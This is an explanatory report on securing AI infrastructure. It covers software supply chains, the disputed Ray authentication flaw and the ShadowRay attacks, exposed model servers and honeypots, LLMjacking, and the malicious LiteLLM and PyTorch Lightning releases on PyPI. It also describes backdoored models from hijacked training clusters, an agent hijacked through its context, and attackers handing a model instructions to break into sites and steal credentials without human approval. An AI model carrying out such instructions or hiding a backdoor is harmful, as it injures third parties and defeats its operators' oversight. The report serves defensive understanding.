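# Securing the Infrastructure Behind AI Systems, and Who Is Responsible for It

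## The computing stack behind AI and who runs each part

AI infrastructure is the buildings, hardware, software and services that organisations need to train, store and run AI models. It includes data centres, the chips inside them, the programs that manage thousands of machines, open-source code maintained by outside developers, public libraries of model files, and the servers that process users' requests. Securing it means preventing intruders from stealing or secretly altering what these parts hold, or shutting them down. Many organisations share this work because hardly any AI product runs on equipment and software from a single owner.

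AI systems depend on a large amount of software. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) picked 48 open-source projects with documented production use, at least one for each job in an AI system, and counted their dependencies. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, meaning other packages they need to work. Those packages have dependencies of their own, bringing the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line an operator chooses, dependencies bring in nearly four more. The real figure for such a stack is probably higher, because the 48 projects are a sample and the count misses some of what C and C++ programs pull in. Many organisations now run parts of this stack themselves. The cloud-security company Wiz reported that at least 57% of organisations have self-hosted AI agent technology (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

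### From training data to a user's request

A company that trains a language model and sells access to it collects text from web crawls and data vendors, filters out duplicates and junk, and pays people to label or rank examples. Programs break the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the text well. The weights are saved in one or more files, called a checkpoint. Anyone who copies the checkpoint can run the model without the developer.

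All of this happens in data centres. A cloud company such as Microsoft or Google usually operates the building, though some AI companies have their own. The operator looks after power, cooling, locks and guards. The physical controls in OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) include two-person rules, under which nobody does sensitive work alone, and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out.

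The building holds racks of accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training and running models. The chip maker writes the firmware, the built-in programs that start and control a chip, and normally also the driver through which other software uses it. Whoever operates the machines has to install the updates. Cesarano and Monperrus note that even a legitimate driver update can change how a chip carries out its calculations, which can affect both training and a finished model's answers.

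A training run can occupy thousands of accelerators, too many to manage individually, so cluster software such as Kubernetes or Slurm decides which job runs on which machine. The programs that create, configure and command the machines make up the control plane. An intruder who takes it over can command every machine it controls.

OpenAI shows how mixed the ownership of these layers can get. It has rented machines from two of its competitors while still running much of the software that controls them. In an early arrangement, which CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes, published as a case study, OpenAI kept the control plane in Microsoft's Azure cloud and the machines in its own data centre. By June 2024 its research clusters ran Kubernetes on Azure, according to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Google Cloud's 2026 conference session *How OpenAI builds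 Kubernetes GPU clusters* covered OpenAI's use of Google's accelerators for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure* describes how its own staff turn data-centre designs into working supercomputers and run Kubernetes on them.

The company installs software packages on those machines. Firms, universities and volunteers publish these packages through public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Model registries distribute finished model files in a similar way, and Hugging Face runs the hub where most developers get open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download). The company that installs a package or model has to decide whether to trust it.

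An inference server such as vLLM or SGLang loads the weights and computes replies to users' questions. Operators often shrink the weights first by storing each number less precisely, so the file in service can differ from the one training produced but have the same name. For a closed model, the developer runs these servers or has a cloud company do it. For an open-weight model, the operator may be a specialist inference company or the firm using the model.

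The last layer is the application, such as a chatbot, search box or coding assistant, which sends the request. It adds instructions, fetches documents and may let the model call other programs. The firm that offers the application generally runs it and buys the layers underneath. *AI infrastructure security* (Boira, 2026) cites a Menlo Ventures figure that companies buy 76% of their AI solutions and build the rest. It also cites a BentoML survey in which 77% of organisations ran inference on public cloud and 30% on their own premises, with some doing both. According to Help Net Security's *Why CISOs need to understand the AI tech stack*, a firm's data team may own the training pipelines, its developers the applications and its IT department the infrastructure, and these teams miss risks if each works alone.

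### What an intruder can do

Security engineers sort harm into failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read something, and it fails when a thief copies a model's weights. Integrity means nobody has altered something without permission. It fails when an attacker replaces a model file with a tampered one, perhaps one that passes the usual tests and misbehaves only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Availability means a system works when people need it, and it fails when an intruder or a power cut takes a cluster offline.

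The integrity of a trained model is unusually hard to check. With ordinary software, an independent party can rebuild a program from its source code and compare hashes, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If the build is repeatable and the hashes differ, someone has tampered with something. Training isn't repeatable in this way, because accelerators carry out operations in a varying order and tiny rounding differences build up over millions of steps. Two runs of the same procedure that no one has tampered with still produce different weights. A hash can confirm that a file is the one the developer released, but it cannot show what happened while the developer was making it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model with a valid chain of signatures. They propose using hashes to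 check the repeatable stages, such as cleaning data and converting formats, and using attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software is running, for training itself. They acknowledge that this kind of attestation does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

An intruder who exploits a flaw in an inference server will probably start inside a container, a packaged program that runs apart from others on the machine but shares the machine's operating system. Sharing the operating system lets containers use fewer resources, but it also weakens the isolation between them, because a flaw in the operating system can give the intruder access to the whole machine. There the intruder looks for credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program use a system. One key might open a storage account, and another might open the control plane.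 Moving from the first machine to others in this way is called lateral movement. If the first machine also serves other tenants, the customers whose work runs on shared hardware, the intruder may be able to reach their data without moving to another machine.

Wiz researchers spent about a year testing three AI providers, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and reached confidential data and models across the platforms, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024).

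Defenders usually put an obstacle at each step. OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research clusters describes extra isolation for containers that run riskier tasks, approval by several people before anyone can open storage that holds sensitive weights, permissions that expire, and a block on outgoing network traffic except to approved destinations. Blocking outgoing traffic matters because a thief who reaches the weights still has to move a very large file out of the cluster. OpenAI also reported that an outside consultancy had tried to break in, but the account does not give the results.

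Who must provide each safeguard depends on what the customer rents. *Infrastructure*, an unsigned chapter in an online book on AI security, explains how this division of security duties between provider and customer, known as shared responsibility, varies. A firm that rents machines with GPUs must patch the operating system, set the network rules and manage its own accounts, while the provider is responsible for the building, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine among customers. A firm that only sends requests to someone else's model hands over nearly all of its duties, but it must still secure its prompts, its handling of the answers and the connection to its other systems. Providers publish more detailed divisions, but customers of every kind tend to assume that the provider covers more than it does.

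### A distinct problem, or cloud security left undone

Practitioners disagree about whether securing AI infrastructure deserves a field of its own. Those who think it does can point to several problems that ordinary cloud customers do not face, starting with protecting model weights. A leading model takes vast amounts of computing to produce, and a thief can copy the resulting weights. Companies can keep other valuable files, such as the master keys behind web certificates or the keys to a cryptocurrency exchange's reserves, on machines with no internet connection. OpenAI argued in May 2024 that weights cannot be kept offline because nearly all their usefulness comes from being online, where servers use them to answer customers and researchers use them to build the next model. A machine also has to decrypt the weights before it can use them.

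The software around the model weights is new and is released quickly. Datadog, which sells monitoring tools, says AI resources often launch without adequate controls on access, permissions and logging. AI agents also help write some of the new code. SiliconANGLE cites research by LogicStar AI and ETH Zürich that found agents involved in up to 10% of public pull requests, which are proposed changes to open-source projects.

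Accelerators are scarce and expensive, so operators share them among many teams or customers and delay patches that would interrupt a job. Confidential computing, a chip-level protection that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing, reached GPUs long after it reached ordinary processors, and OpenAI still called the GPU versions nascent in 2024.

Code can also arrive in unexpected ways. Some model-file formats can run a program when someone opens the file, so opening a downloaded model can install software. AI agents run code that a model has just written, possibly without anyone having read it. Unfamiliar code on a web server is a sign of a break-in, but machines that host agents run such code routinely, so the people monitoring them need another way to recognise an attack.

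The same unsigned chapter, *Infrastructure*, subtitled "AI Is Just Cloud at Scale", gives the fullest statement of the opposing view. It compares inference endpoints to web servers, training pipelines to the pipelines that build and release ordinary software, and model registries to container registries. Each, it argues, needs controls that cloud engineers already know, namely narrow permissions, separate networks, verified packages and logs that an intruder cannot erase. In the chapter's words, "The GPU doesn't change the threat model." It blames failures on shortcuts, such as giving a training job a powerful account to avoid an afternoon of debugging permission errors, or putting the whole cluster on one flat network because mapping the data flows is tedious. Calling AI special makes matters worse, according to the chapter, because it gives the security team a reason to treat the system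 as somebody else's responsibility.

Much of the industry more or less agrees that the usual security fundamentals still apply to AI. *AI and cyber security new vulnerabilities CISOs must address*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends essentially the same fundamentals as before, with a few changes. Wiz's *AI Misconfigurations* attributes most AI security incidents to basic configuration mistakes. The evidence is weaker than these claims suggest. The Wiz chapter's main example is an unnamed healthcare company, and Wiz sells tools for finding configuration mistakes.

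Boira, who writes for the security vendor Sysdig, argues instead that AI infrastructure security should have its own category. But he grants that AI "is still a workload running somewhere" and asks for the same depth of control as any valuable cloud system gets, or arguably more. His evidence is a list of twelve attacks and vulnerabilities from 2023 to early 2026. He writes that the way in was always infrastructure and never a manipulated prompt. That is an overstatement, because one entry involves hijacking an agent's context so that the agent misuses its powers, which is hard to tell apart from manipulating a prompt.

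Accounts, networks and logs in the AI stack closely match their conventional counterparts, but the model registry does not. An engineer can inspect a container image or rebuild it from source, but nobody can determine a model's behaviour by reading its weights or retrain it to get an identical copy. Verifying before installing is therefore only partly effective for models. Attackers have also started to specialise. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks on the company's decoy servers, with tools adapted to the internals of each AI service.

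*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, falls between the two camps. It supplements existing security practice rather than replacing it, but it describes AI vulnerabilities as more opaque and harder to predict than those of other computer systems, and sometimes inherent in the model or its training data, where they are difficult to fix. NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft and has renamed the project the Cyber SI Profile, with "SI" for super intelligence. The draft's middle position seems about right. Ordinary controls, properly applied, would probably block most of the known ways in. The new problems are mainly the damage a single theft can do and the difficulty of telling whether a model is still the one its developer meant to make.

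### Four questions for comparing risk

A team cannot fix everything at once, and there is no agreed order of priority. Walden and Lynch's *The AI Tech Stack* divides the stack into governance, application, infrastructure, model and data layers. It puts data and models first, partly on the grounds that many organisations already get sound infrastructure security from their cloud providers. Boira's list supports putting infrastructure first instead. Asking four questions about each part may work better than ranking whole layers, since a single layer contains both harmless and critical parts.

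Outsiders can always send something to an inference server, because it exists to accept requests. A training cluster is rarely exposed to the internet, but it downloads packages and data that outsiders wrote, and an attacker can use these to reach the cluster without connecting to it.

A part of the stack matters more if it stores keys to other parts. For example, the systems that automatically build and release software hold credentials for package registries, model registries and live clusters, and everything they produce carries a valid signature, including anything an intruder inserts. A gateway that passes requests to several model companies is a simpler program, but it may store a paid account key for each one.

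In the stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, the shared layer of container, build and monitoring software accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the 48 chosen projects, and for most of the indirect dependencies. Little of this software is specific to AI. A flaw in it can affect data collection, training and inference at once, whereas a flaw in one company's chatbot mostly hurts that company and its users.

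After an attack, engineers can cancel a stolen key, restart a cluster and replace a bad package, but they cannot take back what the intruder has already read. Copied weights are worse, because the developer cannot recall them. Tampering falls between the two, and how much of it can be undone depends largely on whether anyone knows where the altered files went. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion image-text pairs that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate this, because no software linked the dataset to the models descended from it.

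## Ray and the AI servers left open to the internet

Ray is an open-source program that runs Python code across many machines. A programmer writes fairly ordinary Python, and Ray divides the work among the machines in a cluster and collects the results. AI teams use it to train, tune and serve models, partly because the largest models do not fit in one machine's memory. Anyscale, the company that developed Ray, counts Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, a 2024 report on attacks against Ray. Ray has since joined the PyTorch Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* describes PyTorch, vLLM and Ray as an open-source base for AI, with PyTorch for developing models, vLLM for inference and Ray for distributing the work.

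Users send work to a cluster through Ray's dashboard, which is part of the control plane. The dashboard is a web page backed by the Jobs API, which accepts jobs from other programs. A job can contain any code, including operating system commands, and until November 2025 Ray could not check who had sent it. Anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could therefore take over the control plane, run programs on every machine in the cluster, and look for the files and keys that other jobs used.

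### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Each got a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws that most security tools use. Anyscale fixed four of them but declined to treat the fifth, Ray's missing authentication (CVE-2023-48022), as a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022*, the entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists it as "disputed", with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The organisation behind the CVE list applies that label without ruling on who is right.

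Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains the company's reasoning. A vulnerability normally gives someone a power they should not have. Ray is designed to run the code it is sent, so Anyscale argued that someone who can already send it a job gains nothing from a bug that also lets them run code. Protection therefore has to come from outside the cluster, through a firewall or private network, as Ray's documentation had told users. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but held back because it feared that users would trust it too much and neglect the network around the cluster. It also conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

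Oligo's researchers accepted nearly all of these facts but objected that people did not run Ray on the closed network that Anyscale assumed. Many of the templates that companies copied to install Ray in the cloud set the dashboard to listen on all of the machine's network interfaces, which could expose it to the internet without anyone deciding to do so. Oligo said Ray's own Kubernetes installation guide also encouraged people to expose the dashboard. Industry experts the researchers consulted had not heard of the Jobs API or the CVE.

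The "disputed" mark also made the problem easier to miss. Many scanners skip disputed entries, and when Oligo looked in early 2024, Google's database had no entry for this one. A security team that ran its usual checks could get a clean result for a cluster that any stranger could control. There was also no fixed version to install, because the maintainer didn't consider this a bug.

### The ShadowRay attacks

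Oligo disclosed in March 2024 that attackers were already using open dashboards, and it named the flaw ShadowRay. Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks, is the source of most published detail on this campaign and the later one. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack campaigns, gives September 2023 to March 2024 as the dates and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors hit, all of which match Oligo's account. The starting date is somewhat uncertain. The earliest cryptocurrency miner Oligo found dated from 21 February 2024. Oligo dated the start of the campaign earlier because the internet address involved had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, which is weaker evidence than a record of a break-in.

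Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. Most of the clusters it identified already had cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave an attacker a persistent connection. It estimated that the machines the attackers might have taken over were worth almost a billion dollars. The estimate seems to be based on rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for the most expensive GPU machine on Amazon's cloud, so it is a poor measure of what anyone lost.

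The job histories show that the attackers copied password hashes, the scrambled form in which a machine stores passwords, more than once. For most of the other sensitive data, Oligo established only that it was on machines the attackers controlled, and described what they could have done with it. This data included database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack accounts. Some clusters also held Hugging Face tokens that would have let the attackers replace a company's published models with altered ones. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. The owner of a compromised cluster has to assume that everything on it was taken, though nobody has shown that it all was.

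*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which came to light in November 2025. New attackers, using the name IronErn440, entered through the same open interface two years after Anyscale's post. They had Ray's own scheduler start their program on every machine in a cluster, so they needed no further flaw to move between machines. They left part of each cluster's capacity free so that its owners would be slower to notice, and they shut down any rival miners. They then used captured clusters to search the internet for other open dashboards. The attackers distributed their software through GitLab, which removed their account on 5 November, and then through GitHub, where they were back within two hours of a removal on 17 November. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of the code, judging by its comments and structure, which is plausible but hard to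 prove.

This time the evidence of theft is somewhat firmer. The attackers copied credentials that gave full access to a live application's database. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server was connected to a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, which Lumelsky and Elbaz describe as everything the company had done for several years. It is unknown whether the attackers copied the drive or any of the custom models on other machines. As with the keys in 2024, the researchers write only that the attackers could have done so.

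Lumelsky and Elbaz give both "more than 230,000" and "over 200,000" Ray servers open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Their caption to the map of servers calls the growth tenfold, which would put the earlier number near 20,000. The server counts come from Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and records which machines respond. A Shodan search can count machines that respond like a Ray dashboard, but it does not show whether a real company runs each one or whether it would accept a stranger's job. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers put online to attract attackers. They confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised and do not give its size. Exposure probably did rise a lot, but the number of clusters that attackers actually held in 2025 is not public.

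### Authentication arrives, switched off

Ray got built-in authentication in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, eight days after Oligo's second report and nearly two years after Anyscale's promise. Saglam (2025) explains how it works in Anyscale's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. The operator creates a secret string, called a token, when the cluster starts. Every machine in the cluster and every user's program must then send the token with each request, and Ray drops any request without it. Anyscale's paid service already had similar protection.

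Saglam called token authentication "opt-out", which normally means on by default, but it was off unless the operator changed a setting. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, an advisory that credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh, treats that default as a vulnerability in its own right, with a severity of 9.3. The vulnerability had a CVE number until the CVE Program rejected it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) reports that the program did so because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and because the entry conflicted with the one from 2023. The program's rules therefore let a maintainer's description of how people should use the software determine whether an unsafe default counts as a flaw.

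The default is now changing in stages, which Ray's documentation sets out:

| Ray version | Cluster on one machine | Cluster of several machines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No authentication | No authentication |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Off unless the operator turns it on | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On if a Python script starts the cluster; from the command line, on only if a token already exists | Off unless the operator turns it on |
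| 2.61 | On | On |

In versions 2.59 and 2.60, an operator who starts Ray from the command line without a token still gets an open cluster, with a warning in the log. According to Ray's development documentation, the same command fails from version 2.61 onward until a token exists. An operator can still switch authentication off, but has to do so deliberately on every machine.

Version 2.59 came out on 2 October 2026, and PyPI has since listed 2.60.1 as the current release, so the change that protects multi-machine clusters, the most valuable targets for an attacker, had probably not reached ordinary users by the end of that week. Many users also run older versions. According to pepy.tech's *ray*, 2.56.1 was the most downloaded version over the previous quarter, with 14% of downloads, though automated testing systems account for some of that traffic.

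A token provides fairly modest protection. Everyone who uses the cluster shares the same one, it never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. In the security guide, Ray's developers still tell operators to keep clusters on a controlled network and use the token as an additional protection. But if a token is required, a stranger who finds a dashboard exposed to the internet cannot simply submit a job, which was all the ShadowRay attackers had to do.

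### The same pattern in other AI servers

Ray's designers assumed a trusted network. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) finds the same assumption across the software that serves AI models, with developers leaving the operator to provide such a network. By default, Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, accepts connections only from that computer. However, its documented set-up for several users makes it listen on every network interface, so an operator who follows the instructions may end up with a public server. *InferD* adds that this set-up made Probllama, a 2024 flaw in Ollama, exploitable remotely with full administrator rights.

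They also cite a measurement of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, covering 15 different serving programs. Authentication and TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, were widely absent. The services without authentication clustered on the programs' well-known port numbers, which scanners check first. They say an industry scan of about a million exposed AI endpoints had similar results. Both count services that respond to outside requests. They show that open servers are common across many products, which one company's search for Ray could not, but they don't show who runs the servers, what is on them, or whether the owner meant to leave them open.

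Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, give some reasons why owners fail to notice that their servers are open. Individuals and small teams without much security experience often install this software. Ordinary scanners cannot recognise many of the products because the scanners' databases are older than the products. AI projects number their versions irregularly, so a scanner that expects the usual scheme may misjudge whether a server has a known flaw. An open server with no password may also have no coding error for a scanner to find.

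Honeypots help researchers see what happens to a server once it is open to the internet. A honeypot is a decoy with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects is at least looking around. Hammouchi and Lenzini's InferD imitates nine kinds of self-hosted AI service, including Ollama and vLLM, as well as several commercial model interfaces, but not Ray. Running a real model would cost money and give attackers something to abuse, so InferD answers every request with a prepared reply instead. It records what visitors try to do without carrying it out, and a rule in the operating system blocks any outgoing connection even if part of the decoy misbehaves. However, a visitor can find out that no model is running by asking a question with a checkable answer.

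InferD's first deployment caught a program written to collect cloud credentials, which arrived from three sources through a feature for connecting models to outside tools. The payload did not match any single known CVE when InferD recorded it. With only three sources, the result is better evidence of what attackers try than of how often they try it.

In the summer of 2026, a Symantec decoy posing as an unprotected AI service logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most visitors were looking for models, trying stolen keys or checking for configuration files left in the open. There were fewer attackers than addresses, perhaps far fewer, since one operator can send requests from many addresses. Still, the log supports Symantec's advice to assume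 that strangers will find and test a new server soon after it goes online.

### Stealing the use of a model

The operators of an automated attack tool tried to use the model on the Symantec decoy to plan their attacks. They sent it their complete instructions, believing that a working model would carry them out. The instructions described about 74 tools the operators had supplied and told the model to look for new targets, break into websites, collect databases and passwords, and install miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. Symantec's researchers pointed out that none of the techniques was new. But an operator who can give a model a goal needs less skill than one who has to run each step. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so its log shows what the operators intended but not how well the tool works.

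Symantec calls the theft of access to someone else's AI model "LLMjacking." An attacker can use an open server, taking processing time on expensive machines from its owner, or use a stolen key to a commercial model and leave the key's owner with the bill. Attackers also look for gateways because these connect to paid accounts. Using someone else's access keeps the thief anonymous and avoids the ban that a model company would impose on an abusive customer.

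The OpenAI tokens that Oligo found on open Ray clusters in 2024 show how the two routes connect. Someone who reaches an open cluster may get keys to a commercial model. Closing the cluster afterwards doesn't stop the charges, so the owner also has to cancel each key. Besides threatening confidentiality, an intrusion can make the victim's account or server appear to be the source of attacks on other people.

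### Is the operator to blame?

There are good arguments for Anyscale's original position that whoever puts Ray on the internet is responsible for the result. Ray's documentation warned against doing so. Only the operator knows which networks a cluster is connected to, and no maintainer of free software can inspect every installation. Compulsory tokens also make Ray harder to run, because an operator must copy the same secret to every machine and give it to every user, and an upgrade can break a working cluster. The worry that tokens would create false confidence also had some basis, since a shared, permanent, unencrypted token leaves many risks unaddressed.

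But the argument holds only if operators had a real choice and the information to make it. Some had neither, because they installed Ray from a template that opened the dashboard for them, and their scanners skipped the one CVE that would have warned them. The same mistake turns up across 15 serving programs, so the cause is more likely to be something the programs share than the carelessness of a few operators. Hammouchi and Lenzini call exposure "the predictable default outcome" when an operator does not supply the isolation that the software assumes.

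The harm also spreads beyond the person who made the mistake. Attackers used captured Ray clusters to attack other clusters, and the 2025 attackers used some to flood websites with traffic. An operator's decision to accept a risk for their own company doesn't cover those victims.

A separate flaw makes it even harder to justify relying only on the network boundary. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, describes how a malicious web page or advertisement could make a developer's browser pass commands to a copy of Ray on the same computer, even if the developer had not put anything on the internet. Ray's check for blocking web pages failed in Firefox and Safari. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. A token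 would have blocked the attack because the malicious page could not read or guess it. Anyscale recommends turning tokens on even for development machines, which goes further than the extra layer for "certain contexts" that it promised in 2023.

Other suppliers had shown that a safer default was practical. TorchServe, a model server from the PyTorch project, requires a token unless the operator disables it, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*. However, PyTorch no longer maintains TorchServe, so its users can't expect security fixes. Red Hat includes Ray in its OpenShift AI product with network isolation and authentication in place, which suggests that companies that repackage open-source software can add some of the protections the original project lacks.

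Nobody has measured how many of the open clusters a required token would have protected, and some operators would have switched it off. Ollama's case also shows that a safe default achieves little if users undo it by following the instructions for ordinary use. But the maintainer had the easiest remedy, because one change to Ray protects everybody who upgrades, whereas a warning has to reach and persuade each operator. It seems fair to hold operators responsible for exposing their clusters, and Anyscale responsible for the two years in which anyone who could reach an exposed cluster could take it over.

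Until Ray 2.61 is in general use, operators still need to turn on token authentication, take the dashboard off the public internet and cancel any key that an exposed cluster held. Anyscale has offered a free tool since March 2024 that tests whether a cluster's ports can be reached from outside, but a clean result does not prove that the cluster is safe, because the company cannot know how each customer has set up its network.

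## LiteLLM and the packages and model files that carry malicious code

In a supply-chain attack, the intruder alters something that a supplier distributes, and the victims download and install it themselves, so a firewall in front of a Ray cluster gives no protection. LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets software call more than a hundred language models through one interface, suffered two such attacks in 2026. Developers use it as a library inside their own programs or as a gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. Either way, the machine it runs on tends to hold the keys to those providers' paid accounts, and often cloud credentials and database passwords.

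### The March 2026 compromise

The attackers got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that a hacking group known as TeamPCP had already compromised. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests the code and publishes new versions, ran Trivy without specifying a version, so it downloaded a compromised one. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe two further mistakes in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and the long-lived keys for publishing packages were stored there, so the scanner could read them even though it didn't need them.

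The attackers used those keys to upload directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. Version 1.82.7 appeared on 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts. Python's standard installer, pip, is a Python program, so installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the malware, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. Both versions collected login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to addresses that appeared to belong to LiteLLM or to Checkmarx, a security company. On a Kubernetes cluster, 1.82.8 also read every stored secret and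 tried to install a back door on each machine.

FutureSearch, a company whose product uses LiteLLM, found the malware because it was badly written. The startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the startup file again, and so on until an engineer's laptop froze. The company's first report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), notes that hundreds of bots then flooded the public GitHub discussion, and that someone using the project owner's account closed it as "not planned". Without the bug, the attack would probably have lasted longer.

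Accounts conflict on how long the malicious LiteLLM code was available on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads, and puts the first user's report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure deserves more weight. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC, which is the safest window to use. Neither download count measures the number of victims, because one automated pipeline may download a package many times a day.

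### Who was harmed

Only a few organisations have publicly confirmed damage. The best documented is Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples, but Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about the claim. Meta stopped working with Mercor afterwards, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), a summary that the OECD marks as AI-generated. The leading AI developers may have had strong defences, but a supplier that used LiteLLM held part of their training data.

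The larger estimates are less certain. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock studied a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. But SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that CloudSEK calls its figures reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. A single login on a contractor's laptop could put a company's domain in such an archive, so the lists are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for identifying who suffered a breach.

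### How one package reaches thousands of companies

A program's dependency tree consists of the packages it uses directly and all the packages those depend on in turn. The developer chooses the direct dependencies but rarely looks at the rest, which the installer fetches automatically.

FutureSearch was itself infected this way. Cursor, the code editor on an engineer's laptop, started a plug-in that FutureSearch had published. The plug-in depended on LiteLLM, so the installer fetched the newest version, although nobody using the laptop had asked for it. The attackers had uploaded that version six minutes earlier, according to FutureSearch's (2026) timeline.

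FutureSearch later found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. Most commonly, in 59% of the packages, developers had set a minimum version but no maximum. If two libraries require different exact versions of LiteLLM, nobody can install both in the same program. Flexible version ranges prevent such conflicts, but they also let in any new release, including a malicious one. The survey leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

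A malicious release of a popular package spreads before anyone has had time to inspect it. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, about 1,700 a minute. PyPI estimates, based on downloads during the attack, that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs took whatever version was latest.

Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages behind 48 AI projects, which gives an idea of how many places an attacker could start. They drew a graph of which projects use which others, then worked out which packages an installer would fetch for all of them. LiteLLM would have been one package in such a list. Trivy might not have appeared at all, because LiteLLM used it to check its code and did not include it in the product.

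### PyTorch Lightning and the cycle of stolen keys

On 30 April 2026, five weeks after the LiteLLM attack, someone published malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning, a package that organises the code for training models. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes them to a compromised publisher account and recommends going back to 2.6.1. The maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces, describes code that steals credentials, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

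As with LiteLLM, the attackers took over a genuine package that people already trusted. Most malware on PyPI instead comes in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, which a careful developer can avoid by checking the spelling. The Lightning and LiteLLM attacks differ mainly in where the packages run. Developers use Lightning for training, so an infected machine may have access to datasets and unfinished models, whereas a LiteLLM gateway mostly gives access to paid accounts.

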